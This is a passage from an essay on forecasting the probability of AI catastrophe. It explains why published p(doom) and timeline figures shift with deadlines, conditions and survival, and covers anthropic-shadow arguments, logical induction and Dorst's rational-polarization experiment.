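Estimates of p(doom) also differ in their deadlines. *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes that most of them aren't directly comparable, and that Carlsmith's covers only the years before 2070 and one type of scenario, while the philosopher Toby Ord's covers the next hundred years. Others have no deadline. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Twelve days later, he gave the same figure on the condition that someone creates superintelligence. Taken literally, the two statements are consistent only if Irving is almost certain that someone will.

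The forms respond differently when years pass without a catastrophe and without other news:

| Form | Published example | Effect of quiet years alone |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 | Carlsmith, for one type of scenario | Falls, reaching zero at the deadline |
| By 2100 | 59 leaders and researchers in the field, February 2026: median 25% | Falls, reaching zero at the deadline |
| Within ten years | Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, September 2026: more than 10% | Stays level if the hazard rate is constant, and rises if the rate is rising |
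| Ever | Irving: about 50% | Falls by however much of the danger has passed |
| If advanced AI exists | Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, 2023: about 50% within ten years of its creation | No change while nobody has built it |

Estimates also differ in the outcome they cover. Christiano's 50 percent was for humanity having irreversibly "messed up" its future. He gave about 20 percent for human extinction as a result of building powerful AI. A newspaper could quote either figure as his p(doom). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived.

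In principle, a deadline should matter a good deal to estimates of risk. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, tested this in 2023 by adding "within the next 100 years" to the extinction question it gave some participants. Its *FAQ* says that it assigned the versions at random, so comparing the answers shows the effect of the wording. With the time limit, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that without it, the median was also 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean was lower with the deadline, as it should be, since a catastrophe within a century is also a catastrophe at some time. The small gap could mean that researchers expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or that they paid little attention to the deadline.

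### How a change of question produces false drift

A forecaster's number can change without any change in her beliefs if the question changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a survey at a Harvard event that adapted the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 percent, about three times the 16.2 percent from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. But the organizers had added a condition that AI development goes ahead "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in. The audience had also chosen to attend, and more than two years had passed between the surveys. Nobody can tell from the two figures how much of the difference reflects a change of mind.

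Timelines are just as sensitive to definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey in which researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that could do every task better or more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the date for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later. 80,000 Hours finds this gap hard to explain, since an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. The 2022 survey had given 2060 for machines that could do every task, so the answer to that question moved 13 years earlier between the surveys. Anyone who compared 2060 with 2116 would wrongly conclude that the forecast had moved 56 years later.

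Mixing up summary statistics has a similar effect. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, and newspapers reported the following winter that its authors had postponed their dates. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replies that several articles had compared the old *most likely* year with a new *median*. In a distribution with a long right tail, the most likely year usually comes before the median, so this comparison makes a forecast look postponed even when it hasn't changed. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the shift looks larger if it is measured from 2027.

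A change in the conditions a forecast assumes is harder to spot. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had been unclear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed no such slowdown. They decided to forecast from then on what happens if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", which they think is more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is.

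Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows it down and a 10 percent chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30 percent likely. Her overall estimate is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10, or 52 percent. If she switches to forecasting without a slowdown, her published number rises to 70 percent, even though neither AI nor her view of it has changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder at mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Some of that change may come from stating the forecast's condition more clearly, but the medians alone don't show how much.

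The choice of condition can matter even more for estimates of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts, respondents judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years under business as usual, but only five that likely with practical countermeasures in place.

A conditional estimate can change on average even when its condition stays the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks a frightening AI accident is 50 percent likely next year. Of 100 equally likely futures, 50 contain the accident, and governments respond by slowing AI down in 40 of them. In the other ten, the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. Of the 50 futures with no accident, 40 have no slowdown, and the chance of catastrophe in those 40 is 10 percent. So her p(doom) if nobody slows AI down is (5 + 4)/50, or 18 percent. Next year that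 estimate will be 50 percent if the accident happens and 10 percent if it doesn't, which averages 30 percent. She can coherently expect this 12-point rise because the accident would raise the estimate but also make its condition less likely to hold.

The same mechanism can move a conditional arrival date earlier on average if fast progress would provoke a slowdown. The effect disappears if the forecaster is estimating when AI *would* arrive if nobody slowed it, regardless of what people actually do. That date is a fixed unknown, so the ordinary rule applies to its mean. The AI Futures wording allows either reading.

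### Putting two estimates on the same footing

Suppose a group of experts said in 2021 that an AI catastrophe by 2070 was 10 percent likely. In 2026 the group gives 12 percent to a catastrophe within thirty years, provided that someone builds human-level AI in that time. To find out whether the group has become more worried:

1. Check that both figures concern the same outcome. If one means extinction and the other includes loss of control, the comparison needs a separate estimate for each. Here, assume they match.
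2. Remove the condition. If the group thinks human-level AI is 80 percent likely in that time, and that there will be no AI catastrophe without it, its estimate is 0.8 × 12, or 9.6 percent by 2056.
3. Extend both figures to the same date. With a constant hazard rate, 9.6 percent over 30 years becomes 1 − 0.904^(44/30), or 13.8 percent over the 44 years to 2070.
4. Work out what the older estimate should be by now. Five of its 49 years have passed without a catastrophe, so it should have fallen to 1 − 0.9^(44/49), or 9.0 percent.
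5. Repeat the calculation with a different assumption about when the danger comes.

With a constant hazard rate, the group's estimate has risen by almost five points, more than the two-point rise in the published figures. But if all the danger lies between 2030 and 2056, the older estimate should still be 10 percent. The newer one is 9.6 percent by 2070, so the group is slightly less worried than before. Unless the experts say when they expect the danger, we can't tell from their two figures whether they have changed their minds.

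Some estimates can't be reconciled by arithmetic. Suppose someone gave a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years, assuming no regulation or slowdown. To compare this with Irving's 50 percent, we would need to know how likely the first person thinks regulation or a slowdown is, and how much of Irving's 50 percent falls within three years.

For timelines, it is best to ask each forecaster for the probability that the AI will arrive by one fixed date. That probability should stay level on average, as long as the average includes the cases in which the AI arrives. If only medians are available, they should at least be for the same milestone and under the same condition. In one recent change, the milestone was the same and the condition nearly so. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is a system that a company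 would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their main reason was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, from which they calculated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

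## Why can stated risk fall simply because the forecaster is still alive?

Nobody can publish a p(doom) after human extinction, so every recorded estimate comes from a world where humanity has survived so far. These estimates can fall on average even if every forecaster is coherent, because conservation of expected evidence keeps the average constant only across all possible outcomes, including those that leave nobody to make a forecast.

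### Five safe years

Suppose a forecaster gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the dangerous one, AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction in each year that people are still alive. On the safe one, it has no chance of doing so. Five years without extinction have a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, if the dangerous hypothesis is true, and 100 percent if the safe one is. If she lives through those years, her credence in the dangerous hypothesis should become

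(0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 1) = 37 percent.

She can work this out in advance. In five years she will be either at 37 percent or dead, so she knows that any credence she then holds will be lower than her present one. This looks like a predictable drift, but it leaves out the cases where AI causes extinction within five years, which have a probability of 0.5 × 0.41, or about 20 percent. In those cases the dangerous hypothesis is certainly true, so they enter the average with a credence of 1:

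0.205 × 1 + 0.795 × 0.371 = 0.50.

The rule still applies even though nobody would be alive to hold that credence of 1. It uses only the credence she gives the dangerous hypothesis today, on the supposition that people don't survive.

If her p(doom) has a deadline, it falls partly because less time remains, as with the ten-sided die, and partly because she has learned that the hazard is probably lower than she feared. The middle column shows what her estimates would be if she let time pass but learned nothing from it:

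| Estimate | At the start | After five safe years, with no learning | After five safe years, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is 10% a year | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Extinction by the end of year ten | 33% | 20% | 15% |
| Extinction within the next five years | 20% | 20% | 15% |

The year-ten estimate falls from 33 percent to 20 mostly because half the time has passed. Either of the other two rows shows whether the forecaster now thinks AI is less dangerous.

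### How much should a few safe trials count?

The hazard in this example is large, so she learns a good deal from five safe years. Small hazards are much harder to rule out. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander discusses the fear that sending Ukraine new kinds of weapons might provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. Some commentators had argued that this fear was wrong because several deliveries had passed without a nuclear attack. Alexander imagines even odds between a theory that each new weapon carries a 2 percent risk and a theory that it carries none. After three safe deliveries, credence in the risky theory should drop only from 50 percent to 48.5 percent. It would take 55 safe deliveries to bring it below 25 percent.

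Bolder warnings lose credibility faster when the predicted disaster doesn't happen. Suppose a pundit puts the chance that a party will end democracy at 90 percent each time it wins, and a friend puts it near zero. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right starts with an estimate of about 45 percent. Alexander calculates that after three terms in which democracy survives, that estimate should fall to 0.09 percent.

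These calculations assume that every trial is equally dangerous. In another of Alexander's examples, a doctor warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an experimental drug, then against 250 and then 500. The patient survives each dose, concludes that the doctor is a fraud, and dies after taking 1,000. Alexander thinks AI is like the drug because each generation of models is more powerful than the last. He says critics of SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, made the patient's mistake when they argued that earlier, smaller models had also caused alarm and turned out to be safe. He is right that a small model's safety is weak evidence that a much larger one is safe, but it still counts against anyone who was confident that the small model would be dangerous.

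### The anthropic shadow

All this assumes that survivors can treat their survival as evidence. The blog post *We live in the luckiest timeline* disputes this, arguing that people can draw "basically zero insight" about existential risks from having survived them, since they could only find themselves in a world that survived.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, give a more careful version of the argument, mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Their premise is that people can find in their past only events that allowed them to exist now. Scientists who use that past to estimate how often disasters happen are therefore working from a biased sample, and the deadlier a kind of disaster is, the more its record will understate its frequency. The paper uses the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe.

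Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving. The chance that people are alive at the end is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 percent. Survival after an eruption accounts for only 5 of those 55 percentage points, so a survivor has a 1/11 chance of finding an eruption in her past. The true chance of an eruption, 50 percent, is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates when the event would certainly kill everyone. They use this to reject a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived more energetic natural collisions for about 4.5 billion years.

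They don't apply the argument to a few years of AI development, and they think deep history is rarely much evidence about man-made dangers. But no one survives extinction. If their reasoning carries over to the five-year example, the safe years are not evidence of lower risk, and the forecaster should stay at 50 percent.

### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, starts from a different premise, that what a person should believe depends on the evidence she has, not on whether she could easily have had other evidence. He also assumes that in normal situations her credence in an event should match its chance, if she knows the chance. Five safe years have a 59 percent chance under the dangerous hypothesis and a 100 percent chance under the safe one, so a survivor should lower her credence in the dangerous hypothesis to 37 percent, just like anyone else who had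 seen those years go by.

To defend this, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would still be there if Earth were destroyed. In the five-year example, Jill could have watched humanity go extinct, so even a believer in the shadow should let her update to 37 percent when humanity survives. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about Earth's history. Their evidence then differs only in which of them each one is, and Thomas sees no reason why "I am Jack" should be evidence about the hazard. So if Jill should estimate 37 percent, Jack should too.

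Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5, but thinks Ćirković and colleagues draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose people look back over eleven periods of a million years each and find one eruption. They want to compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption is 1/2 per period with the hypothesis that it is 1/11.

- Surviving eleven periods has a probability of 0.14 percent if the chance is 1/2 and 39 percent if it is 1/11. Survival therefore favors the lower figure by about 280 to 1.
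- Given survival, finding exactly one eruption has a probability of 39 percent if the chance is 1/2 and 10 percent if it is 1/11. This favors the higher figure by about 4 to 1.
- Together, the evidence favors the lower figure by about 72 to 1.

The shadow argument accounts for the 4 but not the 280. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, like trusting a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

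He also explains why the shadow argument is tempting. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is not evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. The forecaster in the five-year example is like someone in the second group, since she was there from the start and wasn't selected for having survived.

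The same distinction applies to a common argument about AI. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* criticizes the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun for arguing that AI is probably safe because people wrongly feared earlier technologies. Their sample is biased if they chose only technologies that turned out well, just as a sample of centenarians is biased toward people who survived. Humanity's survival would be fair evidence about earlier technologies if they counted every one that people had ever feared, though it might still be weak evidence about AI.

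### Testing the two views

The five-year example gives a direct test. Suppose the forecaster plans to stay at 50 percent if she survives. Extinction would still make the dangerous hypothesis certain, so her average is now

0.205 × 1 + 0.795 × 0.5 = 60 percent,

which is ten points above her present credence. Starting at 60 percent wouldn't help, because the average would then be higher still. She is in the same position as the judge in the witch trial, since one outcome would raise her estimate and no outcome would lower it.

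Christopher King's *Anthropically Blind* gives an example in which this mistake lowers the expected reward. A coin is equally likely to be fair or to land on "zero" every time, and the player dies if it lands on "one". Before each flip she states the probability of a "one", and her friend receives cookies based on her accuracy, even if she dies. After seven zeros, a player who ignored her survival would still say 25 percent, while ordinary updating gives 1 in 258. A player choosing her strategy before the game can see that updating will earn her friend more cookies on average.

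King's argument applies only if the player exists before the danger begins. He admits that it doesn't strictly cover dangers that predate his birth, such as much of the Cold War, and that he finds these cases puzzling. This problem matters for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but much less for AI, because the people who have published a p(doom) since 2016 were alive throughout that period.

Thomas's second premise is more open to dispute. Some philosophers think a person should reason as if she were randomly drawn from a group of observers, and a catastrophe changes the number of observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, the group is the observers in whichever world is real, while under the self-indication assumption it is all possible observers, which gives extra weight to worlds with large populations. In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too*, Jessica Taylor applies both assumptions to a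 cold war that has either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction. Starting from even odds, people born afterwards should favor the lower risk by 90 to 1 under either assumption.

The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions don't always agree so closely. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, opened by Rose (2024) and also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a commenter named Trammell compared yearly extinction risks of 50 and 10 percent. If the world can last at most two years, one safe year lowers credence in the higher risk from 50 percent to 36 percent on both assumptions. If it can last three, credence falls to 40 percent on self-sampling and 36 percent on self-indication. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found a similar gap with two inhabited planets. A slight anthropic shadow may therefore remain on the self-sampling assumption, but survival still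 lowers the estimate in all these cases. To keep it at 50 percent, a person would have to reason as if drawn only from observers at her own stage of history, and neither commenter knew of anyone who had argued for that.

Thomas therefore has the stronger argument, at least for AI. Survival is evidence that the hazard is low, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely survival is under a low hazard than under a high one. A forecaster who put the hazard at zero after five years without a catastrophe would be overconfident, like someone who concluded from five tails in a row that a coin could never land heads.

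### Why survivors can still become more worried

A survivor's estimate can still rise if she sees a warning sign. In the five-year example, survival multiplies the odds on the dangerous hypothesis by 0.59, so a sign outweighs survival if it is more than 1.7 times as likely under that hypothesis as under the safe one. Suppose that people who survive the five years have a 60 percent chance of seeing a frightening accident if AI is dangerous and a 20 percent chance if it is safe. A survivor who sees the accident raises her estimate to 64 percent, and one who doesn't lowers hers to 23 percent. About 35 percent of survivors see it, so the average estimate among survivors is still 37 percent.

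Stated risk can also rise while the forecaster survives. If nobody can build a dangerous system before year six, the 10 percent hazard doesn't begin until then, so surviving the first five years gives her no evidence and she stays at 50 percent. But her estimate of extinction within the next five years rises from zero to 20 percent. The woman on the river could likewise grow more worried before she reached any waterfall. The doctor's warnings can also become more urgent. If one of four doses is certain to be the first lethal one, with equal chances for each, the first dose has a 25 percent chance of killing the patient. If the patient survives three doses, the fourth is certain to be lethal.

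For a question about extinction by a fixed date, the survivors' average can't rise. Let p be a forecaster's estimate today, d the chance of extinction before she next gives one, and m the average of the estimates she might give if she survives. Since extinction counts as 1,

p = d × 1 + (1 − d) × m, and so m = (p − d)/(1 − d),

which is never greater than p. This already allows for warning signs, since m averages over survivors who see them and survivors who don't.

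The effect is small unless much of the danger has already passed. Suppose coherent forecasters in 2016 put extinction by 2100 at 10 percent and extinction by 2026 at 1 percent. Those alive in 2026 should average 9/99, or 9.1 percent. If they actually average 15 percent, survival can't explain any of the rise, and the gap to explain is 5.9 points rather than the 5 points between 10 and 15.

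## Can a belief move predictably when no new evidence arrives?

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith published a report that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent. Soon afterwards he decided that this was too low and more than doubled it. A coherent forecaster can double her credence, provided she gave herself at most a 50 percent chance of doing so beforehand. But Carlsmith says he changed his estimate mainly because he thought about what it implied and found that he didn't believe it. He allows that he may also have seen some worrying evidence in the meantime.

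The report had also given a 65 percent chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, meaning advanced systems that plan and act. The catastrophe he had in mind required such systems, so

0.65 × (risk given the systems) = 0.05,

which makes the risk given the systems about 7.7 percent. He was in effect predicting that when he faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92 percent confident that things would turn out well. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

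If Carlsmith had merely become certain that the systems would arrive by 2070, his estimate would have risen only to 7.7 percent. To get above 10 percent, he also had to raise his estimate of the risk if they arrived, to above 15 percent if he still thought arrival 65 percent likely. News about dates could have taken him above 10 percent only if he thought early arrival much more dangerous than late arrival. For example, his 65 percent could have consisted of 20 points for arrival before 2035, with a 15 percent risk, and 45 points for later arrival, with a 4.4 percent risk. His overall estimate would then have been 5 percent, and learning that the systems would arrive before 2035 would have raised it to 15 percent, but he reports no such news.

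### Being surprised by what one predicted

Carlsmith thinks his gut had not caught up with his explicit beliefs. He had accepted the argument for AI risk for years, but the danger felt abstract and hard to picture. When something he had predicted appeared, he reacted as if it were news. In 2023, for instance, researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town, where they organized a Valentine's Day party. Reading about it made Carlsmith more inclined to think that he was living in a simulation, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

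The same thing can happen to a p(doom). Carlsmith imagines the forecaster in his GPT-6 example answering from a distance, before the danger feels real to her. She guesses that a "scary smart" GPT-6 would raise her estimate only to 20 percent instead of 50, so her present estimate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10, or 18 percent, instead of 42. When the model arrives and is as smart as she expected, she goes to 50. Only the first 2 points of that rise, from 18 to 20, come from new evidence, and the other 30 come from seeing up close what she had already imagined.

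She could lose money this way. Suppose she agrees today that if GPT-6 is scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her by then, so this seems a good deal. When the time comes, she thinks it is worth $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting on such a bet.)

It doesn't follow that 50 percent is the right answer. A woman with a fear of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump when she boards the plane, but she shouldn't raise it beforehand. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self more, because that person will have more data and will have taken in what a word like "superintelligence" means. He adds that if his later self looks at advanced AI and feels calm, this should count too. His revision from 5 percent had better support than a feeling, though, because he could divide 5 by 65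 at his desk and ask whether he believed the answer.

### What the rule assumes about thinking

Carlsmith knew both numbers when he published them, so dividing one by the other gave him no new information about the world. Standard probability theory doesn't account for a change of mind like this. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Logical Induction*, using the example of a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you have to go and look, but if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, you only have to think. The second kind of uncertainty, about what follows from information you already have, is called logical uncertainty.

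By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement then logically implies that it is, including the statement that 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone who obeys the laws must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The derivation of conservation of expected evidence relies on the same laws, so it describes someone who has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows, and whose mind only an observation can change.

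In 1967 the statistician L. J. Savage pointed out that to comply fully with the theory, a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would first have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's remark the same year in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, and suggested that people need be certain only of the logical truths they know to be true. But as Garrabrant and colleagues note, loosening the laws of probability this way doesn't settle what probability a person should give a claim before she has a proof. The statistician I. J. Good had seen this problem by 1950. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through calculation alone, as when a chess player revises her estimate of her chances while studying an unchanged position.

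A belief that changes without new evidence need not change predictably. In slides for a talk on logical induction, Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the paper, gives an example in which someone thinks about whether the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7. Her credence is 10 percent after a minute and 1 percent after a day, and with unlimited time it would be zero. She could not have predicted that fall at the start, because for all she knew there was a 10 percent chance that her credence would end up at 100 percent. Her expected final credence was 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0, or 10 percent, just as it would be if she were waiting for the result of an experiment.

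### A market in unproved claims

Garrabrant and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns to treat its own future calculations this way. A separate program slowly prints theorems, and the algorithm assigns probabilities to claims before the program gets to them. Each claim works like a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell that share.

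The algorithm sets its prices against a pool of traders, simple programs that read the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. Suppose it priced every claim of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents. A trader could sell all of them and make about 5 cents on each, on average, since about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader exploits the market if its profits can grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader can do this, meaning none whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, derive several properties from this criterion, including the algorithm's trust in its own future reasoning.

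To satisfy the criterion, the algorithm gives the traders budgets and merges them into one combined trader. Each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. Roughly, it raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever the trader would sell, until the trader stops trading. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. On day n the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, so its total gains never exceed $1.

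The result that matters here is a theorem called "no expected net update". Let P_n(φ_n) be the algorithm's probability on day n for a claim φ_n, let f(n) be some later day, and let E_n be an average taken with the probabilities of day n. Then

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)],

where ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. This is conservation of expected evidence for a reasoner that changes its mind by thinking. The intuition is that if the prices of some recognizable class of claims were going to rise on average, a trader could buy early and sell late. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a counterpart of the reflection principle. If the algorithm supposes that it will later be more than 95 percent confident of a claim, it should be at least about 95 percent confident on that supposition. They have to word the theorem carefully to allow for paradoxical claims about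 the algorithm's own future probabilities.

The theorem guarantees that the gap vanishes eventually, but not by any particular day. Someone could replace the algorithm's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion, because no trader can make unlimited profits from a finite run of bad prices. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical and that the bounds on how fast it converges are poor.

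A person's next revision of a p(doom) always falls in that early stretch. The algorithm also learns from its mistakes over an endless supply of similar claims, such as the digits of π, while a forecaster gets only one answer about whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2070. The theorem shows that limited thinking time need not cause predictable drift forever, but not that Carlsmith in 2021 should have expected his estimate after further thought to average 5 percent.

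### Dorst's word search

Garrabrant and colleagues treat predictable average changes in belief as something a good reasoner learns to avoid. Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that a rational person can sometimes expect her beliefs to shift in a particular direction on average. He thinks most people already know that their beliefs move this way. For example, someone with a puzzling pain can predict that an hour of looking it up online will leave her more worried.

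His explanation is that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning it is rational to be unsure what to conclude from it. Suppose Haley has seven seconds to decide whether she can complete P-A-ET, where each dash is a missing letter. If she thinks of "planet", she knows what to believe. No word fits P-G-ER, so she will think of nothing, but she will wonder whether she has missed something obvious.

Now suppose a fair coin decides which kind of string Haley sees. Heads means that there is a word and tails means that there isn't, and when there is one, she finds it half the time. On the standard view, all she learns is whether she found a word. If she didn't, her credence that there is one should fall to (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. Dorst thinks she may also be sensitive to whether the string looks like a word, even though she can't be sure that she has noticed this. If so, it would be rational for her to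 be at 2/3 when there is a word that she has missed:

| What happens | Chance | Standard credence in a word | Dorst's credence in a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1/2** | **7/12** |

Haley starts at 50 percent, but on Dorst's account she can expect to end at about 58 percent on average. She should still welcome the search, because the estimates in his column are at least as accurate as the standard ones in every row and more accurate in the middle row.

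Repeated searches make the drift much stronger. If Haley does hundreds of them with separate coins, her average credence in heads will approach 58 percent, and she will become nearly certain that more than half the coins landed heads. She could have predicted this at the start, when she thought that about half would. Dorst concedes that this violates his original standard, which requires her to expect each update to improve her accuracy on every question. He therefore requires only that she expect each step to improve her accuracy about the searches and the coins, and lets her forget the letters after each step. Haley would refuse these steps as a package, and many philosophers would think that this makes the series irrational.

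### The experiment and the main objection

To see whether people behave like Haley, Dorst recruited 250 English speakers online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each person gave credences about four coin tosses. For some, a string could be completed only if the coin landed heads, and for others, only if it landed tails. A comparison group saw marbles drawn from urns. For half of this group, heads meant the urn held one black marble and one of another color, and tails meant it held no black marble. For the other half, heads and tails were swapped. A black marble revealed how the coin had landed and any other marble was weak evidence, but neither was ambiguous.

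| Evidence | Average credence in heads if heads was easier to recognize | If tails was easier to recognize | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word searches | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Urns | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The word searches pushed the two groups much further apart than the urns did, as Dorst had predicted. This suggests that the drift isn't simply a failure to react to weak evidence, since the urns also provided weak evidence.

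The experiment gives less support to the claim that the drift is rational. In Dorst's model, people who miss a word must be more confident that there is one than people who saw a string with no completion. Among participants who said they had found nothing, average confidence was 42 percent when there was a word and 39 percent when there wasn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Dorst counted only completely confident participants as finders, the gap grew to 52 percent against 45, but he hadn't planned that test in advance. When there was no word, the two groups' average estimates that there was one were still 48 and 52 percent. In both columns of Haley's table, that figure falls well below 50. Much of the drift may therefore have come from people who searched, found nothing and failed to lower their estimates.

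The blog post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* objects that Haley's evidence is ambiguous only because Dorst never says what she observes. If she sometimes has a feeling that the string is word-like, that feeling is an observation, and she can decide beforehand what to make of it. Suppose she has it two-thirds of the time when she misses a word and one-third of the time when there is no word. By Bayes' rule, she should then be at 1/2 if she finds nothing but has the feeling, and at 1/5 if she finds nothing and doesn't have it. These outcomes have chances of 1/3 and 5/12, and finding a word has a chance of 1/4, so her average is

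1/3 × 1/2 + 5/12 × 1/5 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2.

According to the post, real people's beliefs will drift because nobody can track every observation they might make, but this drift is a sign that their reasoning has fallen short.

A commenter on the post tries to turn the drift into a sure profit. Using the table's figures, a bookmaker would buy a heads ticket from Haley today for 50 cents and get her to agree today to sell him a tails ticket after the search for 42 cents, the price she expects to set by then. He would pay 92 cents for a certain dollar. Haley can refuse the second deal, since today she thinks a tails ticket is worth 50 cents. But if the bookmaker instead waits and buys a tails ticket after every search at her new price, he will pay 42 cents on average for tickets she originally valued at 50. Dorst's proof that nobody can exploit her covers only bets whose terms don't depend on her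 price.

The objection is right about a reasoner who can tell what she has noticed. Dorst replies that people often can't, and that a person may know what her credence is without knowing whether it is rational. The philosopher Bernhard Salow, whose work inspired Dorst's, starts from the same connection but concludes that rational people never face this kind of ambiguity. Dorst has probably shown that someone can drift predictably while doing her best, which is weaker than showing that the best possible reasoner would. In either case, Haley shouldn't start at 58 percent, because she knows the coin is fair.

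People who think about AI risk often do something like Haley's search. A researcher looking for ways that AI could escape human control will recognize a convincing scenario when she finds one, but she may not know how to interpret an afternoon in which she finds none. If she lowers her p(doom) too little after such afternoons, it will gradually rise over the years. A critic's estimate may drift down for the same reason if he spends those years looking for flaws in the scenarios. Dorst describes this pattern in people who scrutinize studies about whether guns make society safer.

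### Holding part of the evidence in mind

Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the story of AI systems plotting together to seize power sounds oddly specific. A coherent forecaster can expect only a few swings this large. Katja Grace suggested to him that people can hold only some of their evidence in mind at once, and that which part they hold changes over time. Their estimate on a given day would then be more like a sample from their opinion than a revision of it.

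If Grace is right, news can move a person's estimates without giving her new information. Suppose a forecaster says 30 percent on days when the alarming considerations are on her mind and 10 percent on other days. If the two kinds of day are equally common, her average is 20 percent. Now suppose AI companies start releasing impressive models every month, and she has the alarming considerations in mind on 80 percent of days. Her average rises to 26 percent, even though she fully expected the releases. Carlsmith isn't sure whether Grace's model changes what coherence requires, and suggests that the average of a person's estimates over time may still have to obey conservation of expected evidence. The model does give forecasters a reason to average several days' answers before publishing an estimate.

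### Numbers that were never a full opinion

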